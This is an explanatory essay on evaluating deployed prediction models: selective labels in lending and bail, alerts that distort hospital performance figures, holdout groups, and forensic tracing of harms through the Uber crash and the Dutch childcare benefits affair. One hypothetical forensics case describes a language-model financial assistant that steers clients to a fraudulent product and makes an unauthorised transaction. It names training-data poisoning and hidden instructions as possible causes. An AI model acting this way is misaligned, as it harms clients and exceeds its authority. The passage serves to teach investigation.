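Analysts usually fill the gap by assuming that applicants with similar records would have behaved alike, whether or not the lender accepted them. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It is reasonable if the lender always follows a score calculated from recorded data, but it fails if staff override the score because of something missing from that data, such as a court judgment for an unpaid debt. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) adds that applicants also have private information, which they may use when deciding whether to accept a loan's terms.

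A second requirement is overlap, meaning the lender must have accepted some applicants of every kind. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an evaluator can calculate a single estimate if outcomes are missing at random and overlap is strict. If the decision-makers saw information that nobody recorded, the evaluator may be able to calculate only a range.

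The two requirements are hard to meet together. A lender that refuses everyone above a fixed score has no hidden reasons for its decisions, but it has no borrowers above that score. If it lets staff make exceptions, it gets a few such borrowers, but the staff probably saw something reassuring in them. Approving a random sample meets both requirements, which is why Monedo's 1,967 loans were so useful.

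Lenders without a random sample can still estimate a new model's performance more accurately by including the applicants they refused. Kozodoi and colleagues randomly assigned these applicants imaginary outcomes based on default probabilities from an earlier score, so an applicant with a 70% chance of default counted as a defaulter in about 70% of the runs. They then averaged the new model's performance across the runs. This cut the typical error in AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. The method relies on the earlier score being roughly right about people whose outcomes nobody saw, although in simulations even a badly distorted score gave better estimates than leaving those people out.

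Using the refused applicants to build a better model helped less. The best method Kozodoi and colleagues tried raised AUC on the random sample from 0.798 to 0.817, but treating every refused applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668.

Another approach uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, studied 595,186 New York City cases that courts had assigned more or less at random to 268 bail judges, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose some judges release 70% of their defendants, and 24% of those released later miss court or get arrested. Suppose also that this figure is 27% for judges who release 80% and 30% for judges who release 90%. Extending the line suggests that it would be 33% if a judge released everybody. Arnold and colleagues made this kind of projection separately for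 Black and white defendants.

They then trained an algorithm on released defendants and set it to recommend release in 73% of cases, the same rate as the city's judges. It recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A calculation that used only released defendants put the gap 1.2 points lower, which would have led to much the same conclusion. Selective labels may have mattered less here than at Monedo because the judges released most defendants, while Monedo refused most applicants.

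An organisation can also randomise who sees the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides after an arrest whether to demand cash bail. The judge made every decision, but received the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation only in randomly selected hearings. The assessment is a set of risk scores calculated from age and criminal history.

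This design can show the difference between the number of mistakes the judge makes with and without the scores, but not either total. Suppose there are 1,000 hearings with scores and 1,000 without. Without scores, the judge releases 750 people without cash bail, of whom 150 go on to offend and 600 don't. With scores, the judge releases 740, of whom 135 offend and 605 don't. A mistake is either releasing somebody who offends or demanding bail from somebody who wouldn't have. Call the unknown number of people in each group who wouldn't offend *N*. The judge makes 150 + (*N* − 600) mistakes without scores and 135 + (*N* − 605) with them. Randomisation makes *N* about the same in both groups, so *N* cancels out when we subtract, leaving 20 mistakes prevented per 1,000 hearings. The calculation assumes that the scores affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

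In the real experiment, the scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge followed the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still went against it in about a quarter of those hearings. Always following it would probably have led to worse decisions, since doing so tended to mean cash bail for more people who would not have offended.

### When prevention looks like error

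A hospital that records every patient's outcome can still get misleading figures if its staff act on a model's alerts. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, and 40 of those patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, so its positive predictive value is 40%. The doctors respond and prevent half of these deteriorations. The records now show 20 deteriorations among the 100 alerts, so the observed positive predictive value is 20%, although the model is as good as before. If the doctors had prevented all 40, the observed value would have been zero.

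Performance figures from a live system can mislead because of performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, the blood pressure holds, and the warning counts as a false alarm. Staff may lose trust in the model as a result.

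Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated extra treatment for patients flagged by a published hospital model with an AUC of 0.86. As they made the treatment more frequent and more effective, the observed AUC fell as low as 0.24. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model appears to rank patients backwards. This happened because the treatment prevented deterioration in most of the flagged patients, so those who still deteriorated were mainly patients with low scores.

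The distortion is more serious when groups receive different treatment. Suppose the model is equally accurate for two groups, but 75% of flagged patients in group A receive a fully effective treatment, compared with 25% in group B. Suppose also that, within each group, correctly and incorrectly flagged patients are equally likely to be treated.

| Group | Alerts | Would deteriorate if untreated | Share treated | Deteriorations on record | Observed positive predictive value |
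|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 75% | 10 | 10% |
| B | 100 | 40 | 25% | 30 | 30% |

The model treats the two groups alike, but the hospital treats more of the flagged patients in group A. An auditor who looked only at alerts and outcomes would instead conclude that the model is three times as precise for group B and raises too many false alarms for group A. If the hospital responded by raising the threshold for group A, it would remove alerts that were saving patients and do nothing for the untreated patients in group B. Retraining the model on these records would have a similar effect, because group A would look healthier than it is.

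Unequal treatment can also hide a real difference between groups. Suppose 40 of 100 alerts are right for group A and only 20 of 100 for group B. If the hospital treats 75% of flagged patients in group A and 50% in group B, and treatment always prevents the predicted outcome, then 10% of alerts will appear correct in both groups. An auditor therefore needs to know how many flagged patients in each group received treatment and have some idea of how well the treatment works.

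### Good figures from a harmful model

Deployment can make a useful model look worse than it is, but van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a harmful model can also look as good as it did before deployment, or better. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they stop receiving radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital has taken the treatment away from the patients it was helping.

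To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival for those with slow-growing tumours.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Under the new policy, twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC goes up. The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and the policy made them do worse still, so they became easier to tell apart from the other patients. A hospital that monitored only AUC would think the model had improved.

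Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They analyze a simple setting in which doctors treat either everybody or nobody before deployment, and treat according to the model afterwards. The model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients doesn't change. If doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, and treatment never makes any group worse off, the model is always self-fulfilling, no matter how accurate it was initially.

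Whether the model also does harm depends on what the doctors did before. Treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so a rise in AUC means that this group has moved further from the other. This gives a rule for every combination.

| Patients doctors treat under the model | Before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treated everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
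| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treated no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treated everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treated no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A model's measured performance can fall because doctors act on its predictions and prevent harm, which is a common situation. Suppose a model classes 100 patients as high-risk and 100 as low-risk. Without a preventive drug, 30 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients have heart attacks, and the model's AUC is 0.66. When doctors give the drug to the high-risk patients, only 15 of them have heart attacks. The AUC falls to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its poor AUC and doctors stopped giving the drug, there would be 15 more heart attacks.

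The problem in the radiotherapy case can also arise with ordinary treatment effects. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. But their setting is much simpler than most hospitals, where doctors already treat some patients and not others, and models use many features. They recommend using the rule only to judge afterwards whether a model that nobody tested properly may have done harm.

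A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with actual frequencies, flags improvements as well as harms, because any change in a group's outcomes makes a previously calibrated prediction wrong. It would have flagged the radiotherapy model, which predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours when only 30% of those patients survived. It would also have flagged the heart model, which predicted 30 heart attacks where there were 15.

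A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed patients' outcomes. Either doctors treat each group as they did before, or they have changed the treatment only where it makes no difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, even though many people would take its calibration as proof of its quality. Their proof covers two groups. With more patient types, several may share a score, and gains for some could offset losses for others, leaving the model calibrated.

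This also applies to the lender whose predictions settled at a 20% default rate, because its final score would not have been calibrated before the lender raised interest rates.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling model worse. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. The next version is trained on these deaths and predicts 0%. In the meantime, ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital won't find out because it never offers them the treatment. This is a case of selective labels as well as a self-fulfilling prediction.

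### Reconstructing what would have happened

To judge a model's accuracy fairly, an evaluator needs to know how many flagged patients would have deteriorated without the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate this from how much the model changes treatment and how much treatment changes outcomes.

Suppose the 100 alerts came from a ward with 1,000 patients, and that 10 of the 900 patients without an alert deteriorated. The model flagged 40 of the 50 patients who would have deteriorated without treatment, so its sensitivity, the share of outcomes it flags, is 80%. After treatment, the records show 20 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 10 among the others, which gives a sensitivity of 67%. The figures for patients without an alert stay correct as long as the model affects treatment only through its alerts.

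Write *E* for the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model caused. Then

true positive predictive value = observed positive predictive value − *E*/(share of patients with an alert)

true sensitivity = 1 − (share of all patients who deteriorated without an alert)/(observed rate of deterioration − *E*)

The model prevented 20 deteriorations among 1,000 patients, so *E* is −2%. The first formula gives 20% + 2%/10% = 20% + 20% = 40%, which is correct. The second gives 1 − 1%/(3% + 2%) = 80%.

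The hospital can't observe *E* directly. Ansari and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the share of patients treated by the treatment's average effect on them, then subtracting the same product for the period before the model. If nobody was treated before, 10% of patients are treated now, and treatment lowers their risk by 20 points on average, *E* is −20% × 10%, or −2%.

The method was tested on a million simulated patients. When the alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%, so a true positive predictive value of 40% would appear as 14%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values throughout.

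The weak point is the estimate of how well the treatment works. Doctors tend to treat patients who look sicker, and they notice things that nobody records. Treated patients may then do badly for reasons the evaluator can't see, which makes the treatment look less effective than it is. If the hospital thought treatment lowered risk by 10 percentage points instead of 20, it would correct the positive predictive value to 30% instead of 40%. The method has to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. No test can confirm this, because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have done without the treatment.

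The simulation does little to test this danger, because Ansari and colleagues let information that only the doctor could see affect patients' outcomes but set its influence on treatment to zero in all four scenarios. The good results therefore show that the formulas work when the assumption holds. The error also matters less in some settings. If an intensive care unit is always full, a model can change who gets a bed but not how many people do, so a constant error in the treatment effect cancels out.

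### Comparing the remedies

Causal correction is one of four main ways to get trustworthy evidence about a live system, and they don't all answer the same question.

| Method | What it can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold scores from a random group | Accuracy without the system's influence, and the effect of using it | Some people go without a score that might help them |
| Causal correction | Accuracy without the system's influence | Unrecorded reasons for treatment |
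| Sequential monitoring | Whether performance has changed | Mistakes successful treatment for decline unless corrected |
| Tracking outcomes | Whether people are better off | Other things change at the same time |

The group without scores is called a holdout group. Its members can receive any treatment, but their doctors choose it without seeing a score. Because nobody acts on the model's predictions for these patients, their outcomes show how accurate the model is, and the provider can safely retrain it on them. A hospital can't get the same information from patients who had a score but no treatment. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) rejects this shortcut. One problem is that doctors saw those patients' scores and still decided not to treat them, so the untreated patients are unlikely to resemble the rest.

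A holdout group has to be fairly large. If a hospital with 20,000 patients withholds the scores of 5% of them, and the model would flag a tenth of that group, there are only 100 hidden alerts to check. With a true positive predictive value of 40%, the estimate could easily come out at 31% or 49%. An auditor who wants to compare groups of patients needs that many alerts in each group.

Sequential monitoring checks performance continually instead of once a year. In a cumulative-sum procedure, for example, a hospital that expects 40 correct alerts a month adds up each month's shortfall beyond a set tolerance and investigates when the total crosses a limit. With a tolerance of 2 and a limit of 8, months with 36, 35 and 34 correct alerts bring the total to 2, 5 and 9, so the hospital investigates after the third month even though no single month was alarming. Auditors can apply similar tests to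 gaps between groups.

If the hospital only counts recorded outcomes, better treatment will trigger the alarm as readily as a worse model. Feng and colleagues have designed two versions of the alarm that allow for this, but Ansari and colleagues find limits in both. One becomes less effective as doctors trust the model more, which is also when the distortion is greatest. The other works only if the treatment was not in use before the model was introduced. Neither version estimates how much the model's performance has changed.

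Tracking outcomes is the most direct way to find harm, and van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to prioritise it over accuracy. It would have revealed the extra deaths in the radiotherapy example if somebody had looked separately at patients with fast-growing tumours. But a simple comparison of deaths before and after deployment also includes the effects of a bad winter or a new drug. And if outcomes don't improve, the model may still be accurate, because doctors may be ignoring it or the condition it predicts may have no good treatment.

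Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model to a random selection of doctors or hospitals and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials provide the best evidence but doubt that they can keep up with changes in patients and treatments. A trial may take years, by which time the model needs retraining.

They also suggest building models that predict a patient's risk under a named treatment, such as the chance of survival with ECMO and without it. This would have exposed the mistake in the radiotherapy example before anyone lost treatment. Such models require either trial data or the same untestable assumption about hidden reasons for treatment. Adding past treatment as an input to an ordinary model is not a substitute. Ansari and colleagues warn that it can make matters worse, because sicker patients get more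 treatment and the model may learn to associate treatment with danger.

Before a model goes live, a hospital can run it in the background without showing anyone its predictions. Joshi and colleagues describe such a silent trial for a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model performed worse than expected because the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format differed from those in its training data. The figures from a silent trial are free of the model's own influence, but if the hospital is replacing an older model, they still reflect how doctors respond to the old one.

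### Is it right to withhold a score?

The main objection to holdout groups is that they deprive people of help. Once doctors rely on a tool and its use has become standard care, a patient in the holdout group, who gets no score, may miss a treatment or get less attention than others. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that the usual defence of randomised trials doesn't apply here. That defence is that the medical community doesn't know which treatment is better, and a hospital that believes its tool helps patients can't claim this.

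Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem either. Patients who volunteer to go without a score will probably differ from those who don't, so a model trained on them would work less well for other patients. If the hospital doesn't ask, patients may reasonably assume that their doctor has seen all the available information.

Chislett and colleagues reply that the alternatives also harm patients. If the hospital never updates the model, the model will slowly go out of date. If it retrains the model on patients whom the model helped, the new version will underestimate the risk of similar patients, and everyone will get worse scores. Withholding scores from a small group may therefore prevent a larger loss across the population. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* makes the same argument and stresses that often no other method works nearly as well. Its calculation assumes that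 leaving one person without a score does limited harm, so the argument fails if even one such case is unacceptable.

How convincing this is depends on what the score is for. Chislett and colleagues compare two tools. SPARRA predicts which people in Scotland will have an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors can look up the scores, which the health service updates monthly, but they also know their patients and have time to act, so withholding a few scores probably does little harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its prediction for hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff who may have very little time to save a life. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout group for that tool a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. But a wrong score is also most dangerous in that setting, so hospitals are least able to check a model this way when they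 most need it to be accurate.

Choosing whole clinics at random is a possible compromise. Everybody at a clinic then receives the same care, but care varies between clinics, and the chosen clinics have to be representative. Chislett and colleagues also warn that patients could lose trust in the health service if they discovered that it had withheld their scores without asking.

The objection is strongest when there is good evidence that the tool helps, and often there isn't. Balcarcel and colleagues note that few intensive care models have improved patients' outcomes, and the scores in Dane County did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. A tool can become standard care because staff are used to it, and withholding such a tool doesn't deprive anyone of a proven benefit. Chislett and colleagues accept that there may be real uncertainty when a hospital first introduces a tool. That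 is the easiest time to set up a holdout group, because nobody depends on the score yet.

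## How can a past harm be traced to an AI system?

Trials and holdout groups measure a system's average effect on people, but somebody who has already lost a benefit or a job wants to know whether the system caused that loss. Suppose the imaginary benefits office gives a lodger a fraud score of 74. An inspector visits and stops the payments, and two months later the landlord evicts the lodger over unpaid rent. Before anyone can blame the score for the eviction, they have to answer three separate questions.

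Tracing the harm to the system requires showing that the system produced this output, that the output caused the decision, and that the decision caused the harm. Each of these could be false in the lodger's case. The system may have given the lodger 47 and a clerk may have copied the number wrongly. The inspector might have visited even without the output because a neighbour had complained. The lodger may already have owed so much rent that the landlord would have evicted them anyway.

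Each answer needs its own evidence. The office's logs may be enough for the first, but the second depends on what the inspector would have done with a different score. The evidence for the third is mostly outside the office, in bank statements and the landlord's letters. Even if each of these three links is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is only 51% likely.

### Proof for a group but not for its members

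Suppose the office has records on 10,000 lodgers and a correct score would lead it to inspect 1,000 of them. Because the score is too high for lodgers, the office inspects 1,200. Chance would normally change that number by only about 30 in either direction, so the 200 extra inspections are clear evidence that the error affected lodgers as a group.

However, the chance that the error caused a particular lodger's inspection is only 200 in 1,200, or 17%. A court that asks whether the error more likely than not caused the inspection would reject all 1,200 claims, even though the error did cause 200 of the inspections. If the office had inspected 2,500 lodgers, the chance would be 60% and all of them would win, including the 1,000 whom it would have inspected anyway.

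If the score alone decides who gets a visit, an office that has kept the old model and everyone's inputs can identify the 200 by recalculating each score without the error. If inspectors also use their judgement, the office can find out whose score was wrong but not whose visit depended on the error.

### What each investigator can reach

AI forensics is the reconstruction, after a harm, of what an AI system did, why, and who was responsible. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that the result depends mainly on the investigator's access to the system. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned) and its training data. Grey-box access includes the deployment's logs and settings but not the inside of the model, and black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs.

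| Phase | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data, training settings, logs | Logs, instructions to the model, documents it looked up, actions it took | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Preservation | Sign and fingerprint the files | Freeze copies of logs, settings and documents, which keep changing | Save transcripts, times and the reported version |
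| Analysis | Link behaviour to training examples, compare weights with a good copy | Match up the logs, rerun the parts within reach | Probe the model, build a substitute for it |
| Reporting | Detailed causal account | Partial account with probabilities | Description of behaviour, low confidence |

The running example is a financial advice firm that uses another company's language model as an assistant. The assistant can search a document store, read clients' histories and carry out transactions that pass certain checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have planted bad examples in the data used to adapt the model, tampered with the document store, or hidden instructions in a text the assistant read. A model update or a weakness in the transaction checks could also be responsible.

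The provider, with white-box access, traces the steering to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The advice firm, with grey-box access, finds that the suspicious entry in its document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the transaction checks ran as configured, so it has medium confidence about what happened on its side. The regulator has only the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. Using a substitute model, it can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs. It also learns that the provider has since updated the model. The firm's final report combines the findings and grades each according to the level of access it was based on.

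The provider's high confidence may be excessive. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) goes further, saying that forensics still needs new techniques to determine how particular data affects a model. The provider in the example also implicates its own training data, a finding that a less honest company could have withheld. Nobody has yet tested the four-phase process on a collection of real investigations.

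Investigators also have to decide what to save first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence from the quickest to disappear to the most lasting:

1. the working memory of the chips running the model
2. the full text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents
3. messages on their way to or from other programs
4. the memory of the host computer
5. logs of requests and answers
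6. the store of documents the model searches
7. saved records of the system's actions, and any memory it keeps between tasks
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

Items near the top of the list are lost within moments unless the firm was already recording them. Those at the bottom last for years and often explain the most, but the provider holds them. The organisation that first notices a harm may therefore be unable to get either kind. For a simple fraud score, the list is shorter, and it matters most whether the office saved each claimant's inputs and the model version that scored them.

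### Why running the system again may prove little

An investigator can give the system the same input and check whether it produces the same output. This works for a fixed scorecard if somebody has kept both the scorecard and the inputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the financial assistant recommends the fraudulent product in 2% of conversations like the disputed one. An investigator who repeats the conversation 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the recommendation, and would need about 150 attempts to reduce that chance below 5%. Reproducing the recommendation shows only that the model can give such advice, so the investigator still needs the log to show that this client received it.

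The test also works only if the model hasn't changed. A provider can update or retire a model without telling anyone. If 150 attempts don't reproduce the harm, the original model may have been harmless, or the provider may have fixed it since.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it, which they call model version attestation. A reported version number isn't enough, because outsiders can't check it. One possible design would use a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The provider would sign a hash of the model and its settings with every answer, and an independent body would record the time. The provider would have to keep the old files and, after a complaint, produce ones that match the hash. Somebody would still have to verify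 that the provider ran the model it signed for. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list attestation as an unsolved problem.

### The records of a fatal crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. Investigators had unusually good records, so the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, could reconstruct the last seconds almost step by step. The timings below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

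| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
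| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when the operator took the wheel |

The first question, what the system produced, was easy to answer. Uber supplied the log and a playback of the sensor data, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the software version as 2018.071.3p1. Volvo, which built the car, had its own recorders in it, and their data on the car's movements agreed with Uber's.

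The design rules explained how those outputs led to the car's actions. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to predict the woman's path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would only slow gradually. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

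The third question concerned the human operator as well as the car. A camera facing the driver's seat showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing causes.

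Uber also reran the crash data on software from September 2018. It reported that the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging, but Uber did the test itself. The new software also contained several changes, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

Staeves and colleagues used this investigation to test FALC, their model of the traces that AI systems leave behind. FALC sorts these traces into seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into other software, deployment, and use. For each stage, they list questions an investigator might ask and judge whether existing techniques are enough to answer them. Ordinary techniques are enough for most questions about policies, purchases and deployment, but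 not for questions such as what a model was designed to do or which user input led to an action. Staeves and colleagues advise starting with documents, audit results and version histories, and often leaving the model itself until last.

The crash files yielded 30 kinds of AI-related evidence, all of which had a place in FALC. Of these, 26 fell under governance, such as rules on phones, operator training and test procedures, and the other four came from the system's use. None concerned the model's training or its training data. The test therefore supports the advice to begin with the paperwork, but we can learn little from it about whether FALC covers the stages where forensic methods are weakest.

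A benefits or hiring case usually lacks much of the evidence the crash investigators had. Video seldom shows whether the caseworker read the file or just looked at the score, and there is seldom a second company's recorder to check the first. The harm may develop over months, and a rejected job applicant may not know that an algorithm was involved. These cases also have no equivalent of the safety board, which has no stake in the result and investigates whether or not the victim can afford a lawyer. Even the board's report doesn't settle who must pay, since American law bars its use as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

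### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit from Toeslagen, the benefits office of the tax administration. The office pays in advance and checks later, which leaves it open to mistakes and fraud. It put increasing effort into fighting fraud from 2011, partly because of political choices. The pressure to fight fraud grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, mostly in low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

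The best account of the software is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. From 2013 the office used a risk classification model, a machine-learning system trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Each application got a score between 0 and 1, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. They could withhold payment and ask for documents, but they couldn't see why the model had picked a case.

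One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, but not enough on its own to make it high. Dutch people with a second nationality counted as Dutch, and the model didn't distinguish between foreign nationalities. Non-Dutch parents can receive the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, but no indicator measured whether they did. The authority found the use of nationality discriminatory, and also unlawful because less intrusive data would have been enough.

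The office removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors. Retraining can therefore remove a biased input as well as entrench one, though other indicators may still carry some of the same information. *Xenophobic Machines*, the full report behind Amnesty's statement, calls such indicators proxies and gives postcodes as an example.

Besides the model, parents could come under suspicion through CAF, a team the tax administration set up in 2013 to find organised fraud. CAF often investigated childcare providers and the parents who used them. The team looked up parents' nationalities, and in two cases officials requested details of every applicant with a certain nationality. According to the tax administration, CAF sometimes consulted risk scores to add to a tip, but didn't use them to choose cases.

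If this is true, an algorithm did not select the parents whom CAF pursued, and Amnesty goes too far in attributing the false accusations in general to the risk model. The statement deserves some caution because it comes from an organisation that had already given the authority wrong answers. But much of the harm came later in the process. Under the office's reading of the law, parents who couldn't document part of their childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit and have to repay it. That rule would have hurt them however the office had chosen their file.

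### Three years from a tip to an official finding

The data protection authority received a tip in April 2017 that the benefits office was recording dual nationalities and might be using nationality to select people for checks. In July, the tax administration replied to the authority's questions that it had no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and didn't select people by nationality. In April 2019, the office's director admitted that these answers were partly wrong and partly incomplete. On a visit that month, inspectors saw a citizen's Dutch and Turkish nationalities side by side on the office's screens.

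Even then, progress was slow. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* records that the answer to a July 2019 request was late, and that the authority then demanded one by 20 September. The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, later said the tax administration had misled the investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

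Several other bodies investigated, and each answered a different part of the question.

| Inquiry | What it established |
|---|---|
| National ombudsman, 2017 | The office's approach was disproportionately harsh |
| Government advisory committee, 2019–2020 | The office deliberately sought and crossed the limits of enforcement |
| Government audit service, 2020 | The model used nationality, and staff looked it up in CAF cases |
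| Data protection authority, 2020 | Three uses of nationality were unlawful, and two of them discriminatory |
| Institute for Human Rights, 2022 | People of foreign origin faced checks and further action much more often |

The ombudsman also opened an inquiry into the risk profiles in February 2018, but dropped it that December.

Missing records limited what the authority could prove. The tax administration said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but the authority could confirm its use only from March 2016, because nobody had documented the model's training before then. In July 2013 an official had also ordered monthly lists of applicants' nationalities. The employee responsible later deleted the queries, citing privacy law, but a member of staff found one result in their own files. The authority couldn't establish how often the lists were produced or how they were used. Yet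 in January 2020 the office's systems still contained the dual nationalities of 110,000 Dutch citizens, which it had no need to keep. FALC doesn't cover the decommissioning of systems, where investigators most often have to ask whether deleted data is really gone. Staeves and colleagues suggest decommissioning for future work.

The human rights inquiry, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), examined how the office's methods affected people, regardless of the data those methods used. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior minister responsible, told parliament that the study covered 2014 to 2018 and served to help the institute handle individual complaints. The tax publication Nextens reports that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely as others to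 come under suspicion of fraud.

If discrimination caused the whole difference, it would account for seven out of every eight suspicions against parents of foreign origin. The ratio alone can't show this, because the groups may also differ in income or type of childcare. But the institute considered the pattern strong enough to presume discrimination, so the tax administration now has to disprove it in each complaint. This helps people in the position of the 1,200 lodgers, because the organisation that should have kept the records bears the risk if they are missing.

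Some papers confuse the childcare model with SyRI, a different Dutch system. SyRI combined records from several public bodies to flag addresses where someone might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and municipalities used it in particular neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it because the law behind it didn't sufficiently protect people's privacy. The court judged the law itself, so nobody had to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person. The ruling didn't concern the childcare model or end the benefits affair.

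### Compensation without individual proof

The Dutch government pays parents recognised as victims at least €30,000 so that they don't have to prove every loss, but somebody still has to decide who is a victim. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people who had worked closely on the assessments said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. That would mean at least €600 million in mistaken payments. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry isn't asking for the money back.

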